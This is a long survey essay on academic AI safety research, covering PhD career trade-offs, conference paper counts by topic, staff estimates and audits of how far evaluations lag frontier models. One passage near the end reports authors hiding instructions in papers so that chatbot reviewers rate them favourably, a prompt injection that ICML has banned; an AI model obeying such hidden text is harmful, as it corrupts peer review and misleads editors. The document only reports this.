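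Supporters of university safety research also hope to reach the many machine-learning researchers who have never worked on safety. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, Lang (2023) predicted that growing public interest would bring in more academics than non-academics, because most research talent and conventional research funding were at universities. He offered weak evidence from the University of Amsterdam, where he was a doctoral student: one faculty member had started planning a course with safety content, and four others were learning about safety. He was less sure that safety research would grow faster at universities than at companies.

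Lang's readers mostly questioned what the newcomers would work on. One argued that papers at serious computer science conferences usually have to show that something works or explain a known phenomenon with theory. That reader expected research on chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, and could not see how anyone would write a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans. Another expected most academic work to miss the risk of extinction, but thought perhaps 0.05% of it could be critical because academia is so large. Lang's forecast is easy to check against headcounts, and one reader has since asked how it turned out. Another pointed to Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate of how much academics were already contributing.

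### Training and senior expertise

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thinks that universities are usually the best place to train research leads, the people who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide what to do about the results. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, which was online by May 2024, explains why. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at a weekly meeting whether it is promising, so the student gets feedback on far more ideas than they could test. Professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience, comparable to that of senior team leads at companies, but junior employees at companies mostly carry out other people's ideas. Gleave does not recommend a doctorate for most safety jobs, and says that engineers learn faster in a good company team.

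In the replies to Gleave's essay, one critic wrote that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. The critic also offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Gleave answered that even an ordinary programme teaches students to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often found these steps missing from safety research by people without such training. But he conceded that selective admission might explain much of doctoral students' later success. Comparing admitted students with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to separate the effect of training from that of selection.

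*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. So a doctorate is not necessary to lead research, though it may still help. Gleave also admits that a doctorate teaches students to judge whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety.

The value of senior academics is similarly hard to measure. A participant in the 2022 debate suggested that outsiders should define the problems and leave academics to solve them. Steven doubted that academics were especially good at solving problems defined this way. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, had been well defined for at least two years, and company researchers had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The post's author replied that academics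 had produced SHAP and LIME, two earlier methods for explaining a model's outputs. Both are real achievements, but neither shows how much a given professor would accomplish at a university or a company. Some professors willing to supervise safety students have also been leaving for companies, as one of Gleave's readers complained.

Krueger estimated in 2021 that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, against about three for someone in industry, and described this as faster exponential growth. Growth could continue at that rate only if the graduates found posts where they could supervise ten people each, and such university posts are scarce. One reader expected the field to grow more through good research that gave other people problems to work on. Krueger's numbers are guesses, but researchers could check them against records of who supervised whom.

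### A student's choice in 2027

A student might choose between starting a five-year doctorate in 2027 and joining a fellowship programme before taking a company post. Lawsen, a careers adviser, worked through a similar choice in March 2023. Forecasters on the site Metaculus then gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. Excluding the 9%, the chance that it would arrive after a six-year doctorate was 41/91, or 45%. If work had no value after artificial general intelligence arrived, the delay would be worthwhile only if it made the student's later work a little more than twice as valuable.

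Lawsen did not trust the forecasts, which are now well out of date, and his sum ignores how many years the student would have left after graduating. A slightly fuller model counts those years. Let T be the number of years from 2027 until AI makes human safety researchers obsolete, and let each year in the company post be worth 1. The fellowship and job search take up the first year, so the company route is worth T − 1. The first year of the doctorate also goes on training. Each of the next four is worth r, the chance that someone uses the student's results divided by the chance at the company. After that, each year is worth g, which includes the student's own research and any supervision of others. If T is greater than 5, the doctorate is better when

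$$4r + g(T-5) > T-1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g > \frac{T-1-4r}{T-5}$$

Nobody has measured r or g, so the values below are only illustrations. The table gives the value of g at which the two routes are equal.

| University uptake relative to company uptake | Researchers obsolete in 2032 | In 2037 | In 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Company post wins | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| One half | Company post wins | 1.4 | 1.1 |
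| Equal | Tie | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If researchers become obsolete in 2032, the student graduates just as their skills stop being useful, and no improvement in those skills can justify the doctorate. Gleave likewise found a doctorate unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much better on a ten-year timeline. If the date is 2037 and uptake is a quarter of the company rate, the graduate has to be 60% more valuable each year than they would have been at the company to justify the doctorate. One of Gleave's readers thought a threefold gain in research quality was plausible, which would be more than enough.

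A forecast covers a range of dates, though. A student who gives 2032 and 2047 a 50% chance each needs a g of about 1.4, so those odds on the earlier date don't rule out a doctorate. Another of Gleave's readers used the same uncertainty to argue against a doctorate, because "within ten years" includes next year, and a student still training then will have contributed nothing.

A reply to Lawsen argued that earlier work is worth more because the field is growing and some research has to happen in sequence. If each year's work is worth 15% less than the previous year's, the g required in the 2037 case rises from 1.6 to about 2.2. Lawsen answered that research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, since newcomers will need direction.

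Supervision raises g, but its benefits take time. If the student became a professor immediately in 2032, which would be unusual, their first doctoral students would graduate around 2037. If researchers became obsolete that year, those students would have contributed only the work they did during their doctorates. If that happened in 2047 instead, they would have ten more years to contribute. Krueger thought academia became a clear win within five to ten years, but he was thinking of someone starting a tenure-track job. He agreed with a reader who suggested 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate, which for this student means 2037 to 2042.

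Taking the company job may also do less good than it seems, because the company would probably hire another safety researcher if the student turned it down. If that person would have done half as much good, the student adds only 0.5 a year, and the required g in the 2037 case drops from 1.6 to 0.7. The same adjustment could apply to whatever job the student takes after a doctorate.

The student does not have to settle all this in 2027. *You should consider applying to PhDs soon* (bilalchughtai, 2024) recommends applying after a fellowship such as MATS even without firm plans, because applying takes relatively little effort and keeps the option open. After applying, the student will also know which offers they have, which could matter more than the averages. Gleave would choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a low-ranked doctoral programme where nobody works on safety. Lawsen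 adds that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to enter one if forecasts suddenly shorten. The former student in Germany had decided before starting the doctorate to reconsider it later, and left when the time came.

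## Publication counts and headcounts

The three main machine-learning conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers in 2019 and now accept hundreds a year. The field is still a small part of AI research, and on some topics it has produced almost nothing. Published estimates of its size range from about 2% to about 12% of papers because they are based on different definitions of safety and different literatures. Most also do not separate academic papers from companies' papers.

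### Safety papers at the main conferences

The most up-to-date count comes from a tracker of the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used a language model to sort each of the 55,794 papers that the three accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 into one of four classes, based on its title and abstract. The classes were the safety of frontier models, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

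Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). The 2026 count is already 999 (8.3%), not including NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The number of safety papers has grown 111-fold since 2019, but the conferences now accept more than four times as many papers overall, so the safety share has grown about 25-fold. That figure depends heavily on the starting count of nine papers. Since 2020, the share has grown about twelvefold.

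*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro, covers ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics, and finds almost the same curve. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it overtook the number of AI ethics papers, which was 1,213. The agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, sorted papers into nearly identical classes and included the same three large conferences.

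Silva and Oduro checked their model's labels against those of a model from another developer. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases. They agreed in only 85% of cases on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count, which is moderate agreement after adjusting for chance. One of the two authors then reviewed 34 such disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The total for any year is somewhat uncertain, but a labelling error would have to grow enormously over time to produce a rise this large.

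The growth is very uneven across topics. The tracker lists 657 papers on interpretability (which university groups can study on open-weight models), 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming. It lists 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its users.

*Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly the same, at six of 34 in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025. Their share fell because the rest of the field grew about 45-fold.

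Neither count includes workshops, preprints, company reports or blog posts, and much safety research appears only there. MIRI and ARC published much of their theory online, so a low conference count partly reflects where theorists choose to publish. The same may be true of control research. The count of nine papers covers only those accepted at three conferences, and more work on the subject exists.

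### Growth outside the safety community

The tracker's makers also searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, not counting 45 papers whose texts the makers could not retrieve. The number of papers searched rose by 945, and connected papers made up only 145 of that increase, or 15%. The makers think they missed about a tenth of the connections, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167.

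So most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated safety community. Many of them probably work at universities, but the tracker is not proof of this, because its list does not separate academics from everyone else. The list includes Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and Open Philanthropy, which funds professors as well as nonprofits and, by the tracker's count, is credited in 120 papers. Papers with no connection to the list could come from a university department or a company the tracker's makers did not think to include.

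Among the listed organisations, the leader depends on how papers are counted. Crediting each paper to the organisation that led it puts MATS first with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every author's affiliation puts Google DeepMind first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. The makers say their classifier credited Mila more generously than it did the companies. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 804 unconnected papers from 2026 by the lead author's employer, which would show how much of the growth is academic.

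Better evidence about universities comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research across whole fields. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. They made up about 2% of all AI research, and the number published each year grew by 312% over the period.

ETO's later tables, for 2019 to 2024, put Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 452. Eight of the ten largest producers are universities or public academies. The most productive company has 363 articles, but they average 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

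No institution comes close to dominating the field. American authors contributed to 11,829 articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total. This implies a total of about 56,000 articles, of which Carnegie Mellon's share is only a little over 1%. Over the period, articles with American authors increased by 66%, while those with Chinese authors increased by 365%.

ETO's definition is very broad, and its method includes some unrelated work. Its staff wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles, such as checking for certain keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They then trained a classifier on the labels these rules produced. The result covers only articles with English titles and abstracts. It is good evidence that universities write a large share of safety research in the widest sense, but much weaker evidence about research on frontier models.

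### Six universities and five companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares universities with companies using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

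Despite its wording, the paper's "All Generative AI" label must exclude safety papers. The 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers listed under it add up to 8,261, and the total reaches 9,439 only when the 1,178 safety papers are added.

Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. On this basis, the universities produced 438 safety papers out of 3,578 (12%), and the companies produced 255 out of 1,527 (17%). These totals cover eleven leading institutions and cannot be scaled up to all universities or companies.

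The companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably wider, because the dataset seems to have missed one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. But researchers may cite a company's paper because it describes a well-known product, and a citation does not show that any developer used the result.

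Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while university researchers gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Neither group paid much attention to what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other high-risk uses, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Sixteen university papers and six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery or persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

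A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and the figures have small inconsistencies, such as 57 university papers on medicine in the text but 53 in the table. But *Whose Safety?* found the same gap by another method. The ethics papers it examined drew on deployed systems about six times as often as the safety papers did, and fewer of the ethics papers relied on automated metrics.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' neglect, since records of harm could be used against a company in court. Publication counts cannot confirm that motive, and companies may be studying their deployed products without publishing the results. University researchers lack data, because the companies hold the logs of what users ask and what the models do, and outsiders rarely see them. Hiring more professors would not solve this problem unless the companies also gave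 them access.

### Why the shares differ

Publication counts also depend heavily on definitions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 2,874 papers purely on safety and 609 that mixed the two fields.

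| Count | Papers searched | What counted as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety and misalignment of frontier models | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Much the same, if safety was a main aim of the paper | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences, 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | Broad, including robustness and verification of any model | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
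| ETO | All English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Very broad, including security | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020–March 2025 | Safety, reliability, bias and governance, before and after release | 12% |

ETO finds the lowest share despite using one of the broadest definitions of safety, because it compares safety with everything written about AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone between 2019 and 2024, more than three times its total for safety. Strauss and colleagues get the highest share because they looked only at generative AI research at leading institutions. The shares also depend on the period covered, since a six-year average does not show recent growth, and Roytburg and Miller's count for the latest year leaves out two of the largest conferences.

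Similar shares can also describe quite different sets of papers. *Whose Safety?* and Roytburg and Miller both put safety research at about 3%. But when Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets, they found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's first screening had put only 27% of these in the safety class. It had put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, often because the paper used a word like "safe" in a narrower technical sense. A figure of 3% for safety research is therefore ambiguous unless its source is given.

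### Counting people

Paper counts are a poor guide to how many people work on safety, because many authors write one safety paper and move on. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers in the dataset were all on safety, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one. Some of those with a single paper may have been newcomers who have since written more.

Stephen McAleese counted staff instead. In 2025 he estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. His table has 620 technical staff at 68 active organisations and implies growth of about 21% a year. It lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

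About 130 of the 620, roughly a fifth, belong to groups led by professors or based at universities. This figure is almost certainly too low. A reader from CHAI said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the table, that Chinese groups were missing, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. Mila has no entry of its own, although it led 46 papers in the conference tracker. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. If most safety papers now come from outside those organisations, the proxy is becoming less accurate.

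The table is more useful for theory, where a few known groups have done most of the work. The active organisations that McAleese listed under agent foundations, theoretical research or provably safe AI had 13 staff, including four at ARC. He counted one person at ARIA, whose programme funds many researchers elsewhere, and some theorists work in groups he listed under interpretability. Even if the true number were five times as high, theory would employ only about a tenth of the people in his count.

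### How much adjacent research should count

In 2020, Gavin Leech tried to count academics who would never describe their work as AI safety but might still contribute to it. A researcher who makes robots behave sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings, for example, may help to solve a problem that matters for much more capable systems. Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He multiplied this by the share of their work that might help to control very advanced AI, then cut the result by 80% because they were not aiming at that problem. He concluded that academics contributed at least about as much as the dedicated safety community, to within a factor of about ten.

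In simplified form, the estimate is

$$E = N \times R \times (1-d)$$

N is the number of academics, R is the relevant share of their work, d is the discount for work not aimed at the problem, and E is the equivalent number of dedicated safety researchers. Leech estimated R from several guesses about how far ordinary AI research overlaps with safety. A simpler version uses ETO's figure that about 2% of AI research concerns safety in a broad sense. R is then 1% if half of that research carries over to very advanced systems, or 0.1% if a twentieth does.

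Leech's readers disagreed about the discount. One thought it might be as little as 10% but would not have been very surprised by 98%. The following results are for N = 84,000.

| How much safety work carries over | 10% discount | 80% discount (Leech) | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 756 | 168 | 17 |
| One twentieth | 76 | 17 | 2 |

Leech cited a review of safety research in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the dedicated community. On these assumptions, academics in neighbouring fields were equivalent to anywhere from two extra researchers to nearly seven times that community. Varying the discount alone changes the estimate 45-fold, whereas using Leech's upper figure of 103,000 for N would raise every entry by less than a quarter.

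One critic gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but guessed that dedicated researchers had done around 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount well above 80%. The critic also said that Leech had found nine useful academic contributions over two decades, while the dedicated community had produced two in the previous year that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had come across. He later accepted that his numbers were wrong but stood by the argument, and asked for any measure of useful output that could replace headcounts.

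Leech also predicted that ordinary academic work on safety would eventually far exceed the dedicated community's. This has roughly happened by number of papers, since more than four-fifths of the tracker's safety papers in 2026 have no known link to that community. But his critics were mainly worried about the relevance of academic work, which paper counts don't measure.

Another reader noted that interpreting any total in this debate depends on whether the lines of research are alternative ways to solve the same problem or are all needed for safe AI. Neglecting one of two alternatives does little harm, but if both are needed, progress on one cannot make up for the lack of the other. Whether 657 papers on interpretability compensate for 9 on control and 27 on agent foundations depends on which is true, and researchers disagree about that.

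## Audits of delay and of access to models

Several teams have run audits that compare the models named in published studies with the newest or best ones available at the time. The audits that measure delay all cover applied evaluations, which test how well AI performs a job such as diagnosing patients or answering legal questions. They show how far academic work on AI can fall behind the frontier, but none covers safety research specifically, and safety papers may be faster or slower.

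### The gap in capability

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) carried out the largest of these audits, *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen each title and abstract, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.

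If a paper tested several models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the one with the highest score on the ECI, which favours the paper. They then subtracted that score from the score of the best model that the public could use on the date of the test, *t*:

$$\text{gap} = C_{\text{best}}(t) - C_{\text{tested}}$$

Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points, and about 17% had tested the best model available.

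The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. In the first months of 2026, the most common main models in papers were still GPT-4o and GPT-4, the latter by then about three years old. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the main model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap for the whole set fell to 9.01 points.

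Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, two of which are temporal lag and tier lag. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best one available. Tier lag arises when researchers use a cheaper or smaller model although its developer also sells a better one of the same generation, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. In the 4,014 papers where this applied, the median difference was 12.63 points. That figure is fragile because almost two-thirds of these papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit dated exactly 90 days apart, the longest gap it allowed within a generation. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it lowers the median to 8.54.

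The third part is missing test settings. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, search the web or run code, and their scores depend heavily on whether the tester allows this. Where the full text was available, 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Only about 6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Gringras and Salahshoor started with a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark and applied nine downgrades, such as removing tools, which lowered it to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve a switch to an older model, so the result only illustrates the possible effect.

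About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general from tests of particular models. A doctor or official who reads that "AI" fails at a task may not realise that the study used an old model with its reasoning mode turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative findings had used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no reliable difference.

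### Converting the gap into months

Epoch AI's recent estimates have the best ECI score rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the median gap is equivalent to

$$\frac{10.45}{15}\times 12 \approx 8.4 \text{ months} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10.45}{14}\times 12 \approx 9.0 \text{ months}$$

This is a rough figure, partly because some of the gap isn't caused by delay. About a tenth of the papers have a gap of exactly 12.63 points, nearly all because they used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best model. The conversion puts these papers 10 to 11 months behind. But the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the audit, which was cheaper and weaker than GPT-4, came out three months after it, in June 2023.

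The frontier doesn't rise at a constant rate either. It didn't rise for almost a year after GPT-4's release, and it has risen faster recently. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the record rose from 150 to 174, or about 19 points a year. At that rate, the frontier rises 10.45 points in less than seven months.

The test dates are a bigger problem, because only 18% of the papers with available full text gave one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the researchers had run their tests 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions.

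| Assumed date of the test | Median gap in ECI points | Equivalent at 14 to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 12 to 13 months |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8 to 9 months |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | About 3 months |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 | About 3 months |

The first row compares the tested model with the best one on the day the paper came out, so it is close to what a reader faces at publication. The second row leaves out the time between the test and publication, which adds to those eight to nine months.

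The 746 papers that state their test date have a much smaller gap, close to the one for tests run a year before publication. Perhaps researchers typically choose fairly good models and then take about a year to publish, or those who record the date may also choose models more carefully. These papers are not a representative sample, because 28% of the medical papers gave a date and only 5% of the coding papers did. The median gap was above zero and growing under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but its size depends heavily on the test date, which most papers leave out.

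### Medical studies and claims that last

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured delay in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed. For the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest such model and the study's publication. The mean delay rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

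Some of this increase was bound to happen. Once a developer stops updating a model family, the lag of new studies that use its latest release grows by a quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset about 56% of the expected increase (1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56).

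Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, used the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, not to the time trials take. Among studies of model families still receiving updates, trials lagged no more than other studies, but 62% of all trials used a family that was no longer being developed.

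This evidence does not rule out slow research as the cause. The comparison includes only 22 trials. It also assumes that a study naming GPT-4 used the latest GPT-4 release available when the study was published, so a trial that took two years could look completely up to date. The analysis would count a trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to publish as having chosen a discontinued model. Designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through, as the paper suggests, would help whatever the cause.

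Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, but three preprints that went online on the same day in July 2026 had tested models between 455 and 722 days old. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. Iacono picked the studies by hand, coded them alone and produced the paper in two days with the help of GPT-5.6, so these figures describe only his 40 studies.

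More usefully, he separates the age of the model from how long a claim stays valid. A ranking of models can be out of date after one new release. An error pattern may persist in later models even when their scores improve, and findings about how people learn with AI or come to trust it may last longer still. An old study can therefore remain good evidence if it describes a lasting mechanism. In safety research, a measured rate of harmful answers will probably go out of date sooner than an explanation of what causes them.

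Iacono suggests that authors choose a small set of important cases in advance and rerun only those on a newer model before publication. A paper on attacks that get past a model's refusals, for example, could retest the most successful attacks. Only 3 of the 40 studies had clearly rerun anything on a successor model.

### What is known about safety papers

There seems to be no comparable audit of delay in safety papers. The closest is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which examined the 72 papers about language models that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of these papers study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine methodological problems, with two independently reviewing each paper.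 Every paper had at least one problem, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the problems the reviewers found.

Two of the nine problems relate to delay. In more than a fifth of the papers, readers could not tell exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. More than a fifth also applied conclusions from one model to others without testing those other models. Evertz and colleagues showed experimentally that different snapshots of a model under the same name differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). A safety result that doesn't specify the version is therefore hard to date and reproduce. Evertz and colleagues did not measure how old the models were, and neither did *Whose Safety?*.

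Safety papers may be more up to date than the applied ones. Machine-learning researchers usually post preprints, and Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 3.09 points for papers on scientific reasoning, compared with 12.63 for education. But safety researchers who need an open-weight model start about 8 points behind the best closed models, even before the delays of writing and review.

An audit of safety papers would not be difficult. The conference tracker described earlier has already identified the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor have published a tool that estimates a paper's gap from its identification number, even for papers outside their own set. The main obstacle would again be missing test dates.

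### Where the time goes

A study can lose time while the researchers wait for access to a model, run the experiments, write up the results and go through peer review. None of the audits timed all four for the same papers, but there is some evidence about each stage.

Experiments vary the most in how long they take. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, much of it spent on approval, recruitment and follow-up. Most safety experiments need none of these steps because they rely on automated metrics, which a computer can calculate as soon as the model answers.

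Some safety researchers think writing takes too long. Jacob Hilton of ARC told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

Hobbhahn estimates that peer review takes three months at the fastest conferences. A paper rejected by one conference and accepted by another therefore spends at least six months in review, not counting the wait for the second deadline. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days between test and publication, which is close to the median time from submission to publication across the fields they studied. If that is right, many of the researchers in their audit tested their models earlier than assumed, because they also had to write the paper before submitting it.

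Preprints avoid the wait for peer review. In Iacono's sample, the models in journal articles were, at the median, 339 days older than those in preprints. This is almost twice the 180 days, so review alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Journal authors may also have chosen older models or taken longer to submit, but 40 hand-picked papers are too few to show whether they did.

The audits themselves show how much preprints can reduce delay, and what may be lost by working faster. Gringras and Salahshoor posted their first version on 5 May 2026, five weeks after the end of the period they covered. Bin Tareaf and colleagues took about ten weeks. Both teams used software to extract information from papers. Evertz and colleagues had two people review every paper. They posted their preprint, written for a 2026 security conference, in December 2025, a year after the newest papers they examined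 had appeared. The slower method gave them judgements about experimental design that would be hard to get by searching for model names.

Peer review is unpaid and time-consuming as well as slow, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. The ICML conference has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make a chatbot review them favourably. To get both speed and scrutiny, Iacono proposes that researchers post a dated preprint with their code and data, and concentrate the journal version on the claims they expect to last.

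### Computing power and access programmes

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of GPUs. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, according to Transformer. No access programme for academics is likely to close that gap, but most safety research does not involve training a frontier model from scratch. Researchers can test a finished model just by paying for their queries, and can retrain a small open-weight model with a modest number of GPUs.

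Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that even the cost of queries leads some academics to test older models or free versions, though they could not confirm this with their data. They recommend that grants include money for access to current models. Otherwise, they warn, a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry may do most of the informative testing.

Companies and public agencies already offer some help. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that were open to academic or nonprofit researchers on 19 September 2026. AI companies ran six, universities and a consortium ran three, and the US National Science Foundation ran the National AI Research Resource, which is still a pilot. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer credits, which pay for queries, and seats, which are user accounts for a research group. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific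 groups. The National AI Research Resource allocates computing time, which is more useful than credits or seats to a group that wants to retrain open-weight models. Some of the ten programmes are meant for scientists who use AI in fields such as biology, not for people who study AI itself.

Lavinda found only three hidden requirements for applicants across all ten programmes, though she had expected many. Nine clearly stated who could apply. The problems concerned what happened after the award. Six programmes did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients had used it. Between five and seven, depending on how strictly the terms are read, did not say who was responsible for how the group used the model. In eight or nine, it was unclear whether a researcher could start work without further action by their university. That last count includes programmes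 whose terms were merely ambiguous, so some of their recipients may have had no trouble.

Lavinda had run into the problem herself. She had won a workspace with 25 seats, but her university required a review of any new AI product, including free ones. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data and received an automated ticket. Nobody had replied after 18 days, or by the time she published. This is one case, described by the person affected, and it doesn't show how common such delays are. But 18 days is more than a third of the time that the median leading model stays in the lead, and she had not yet run an experiment. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many awards lead to actual use, how long this takes and whether the work is still going after 90 days.

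Researchers can also lose access to a model too soon. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, compared the publication dates of 5,242 biomedical papers with the dates on which developers withdrew, or planned to withdraw, the models named in them. Of 8,931 mentions of a model, 42% were of one that had already been withdrawn when the paper was published or would be within two years. A third of the papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it or check a reported safety flaw. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but those made up only 12% of the mentions. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest storing the model's weights alongside the paper for work that others will need to reproduce.

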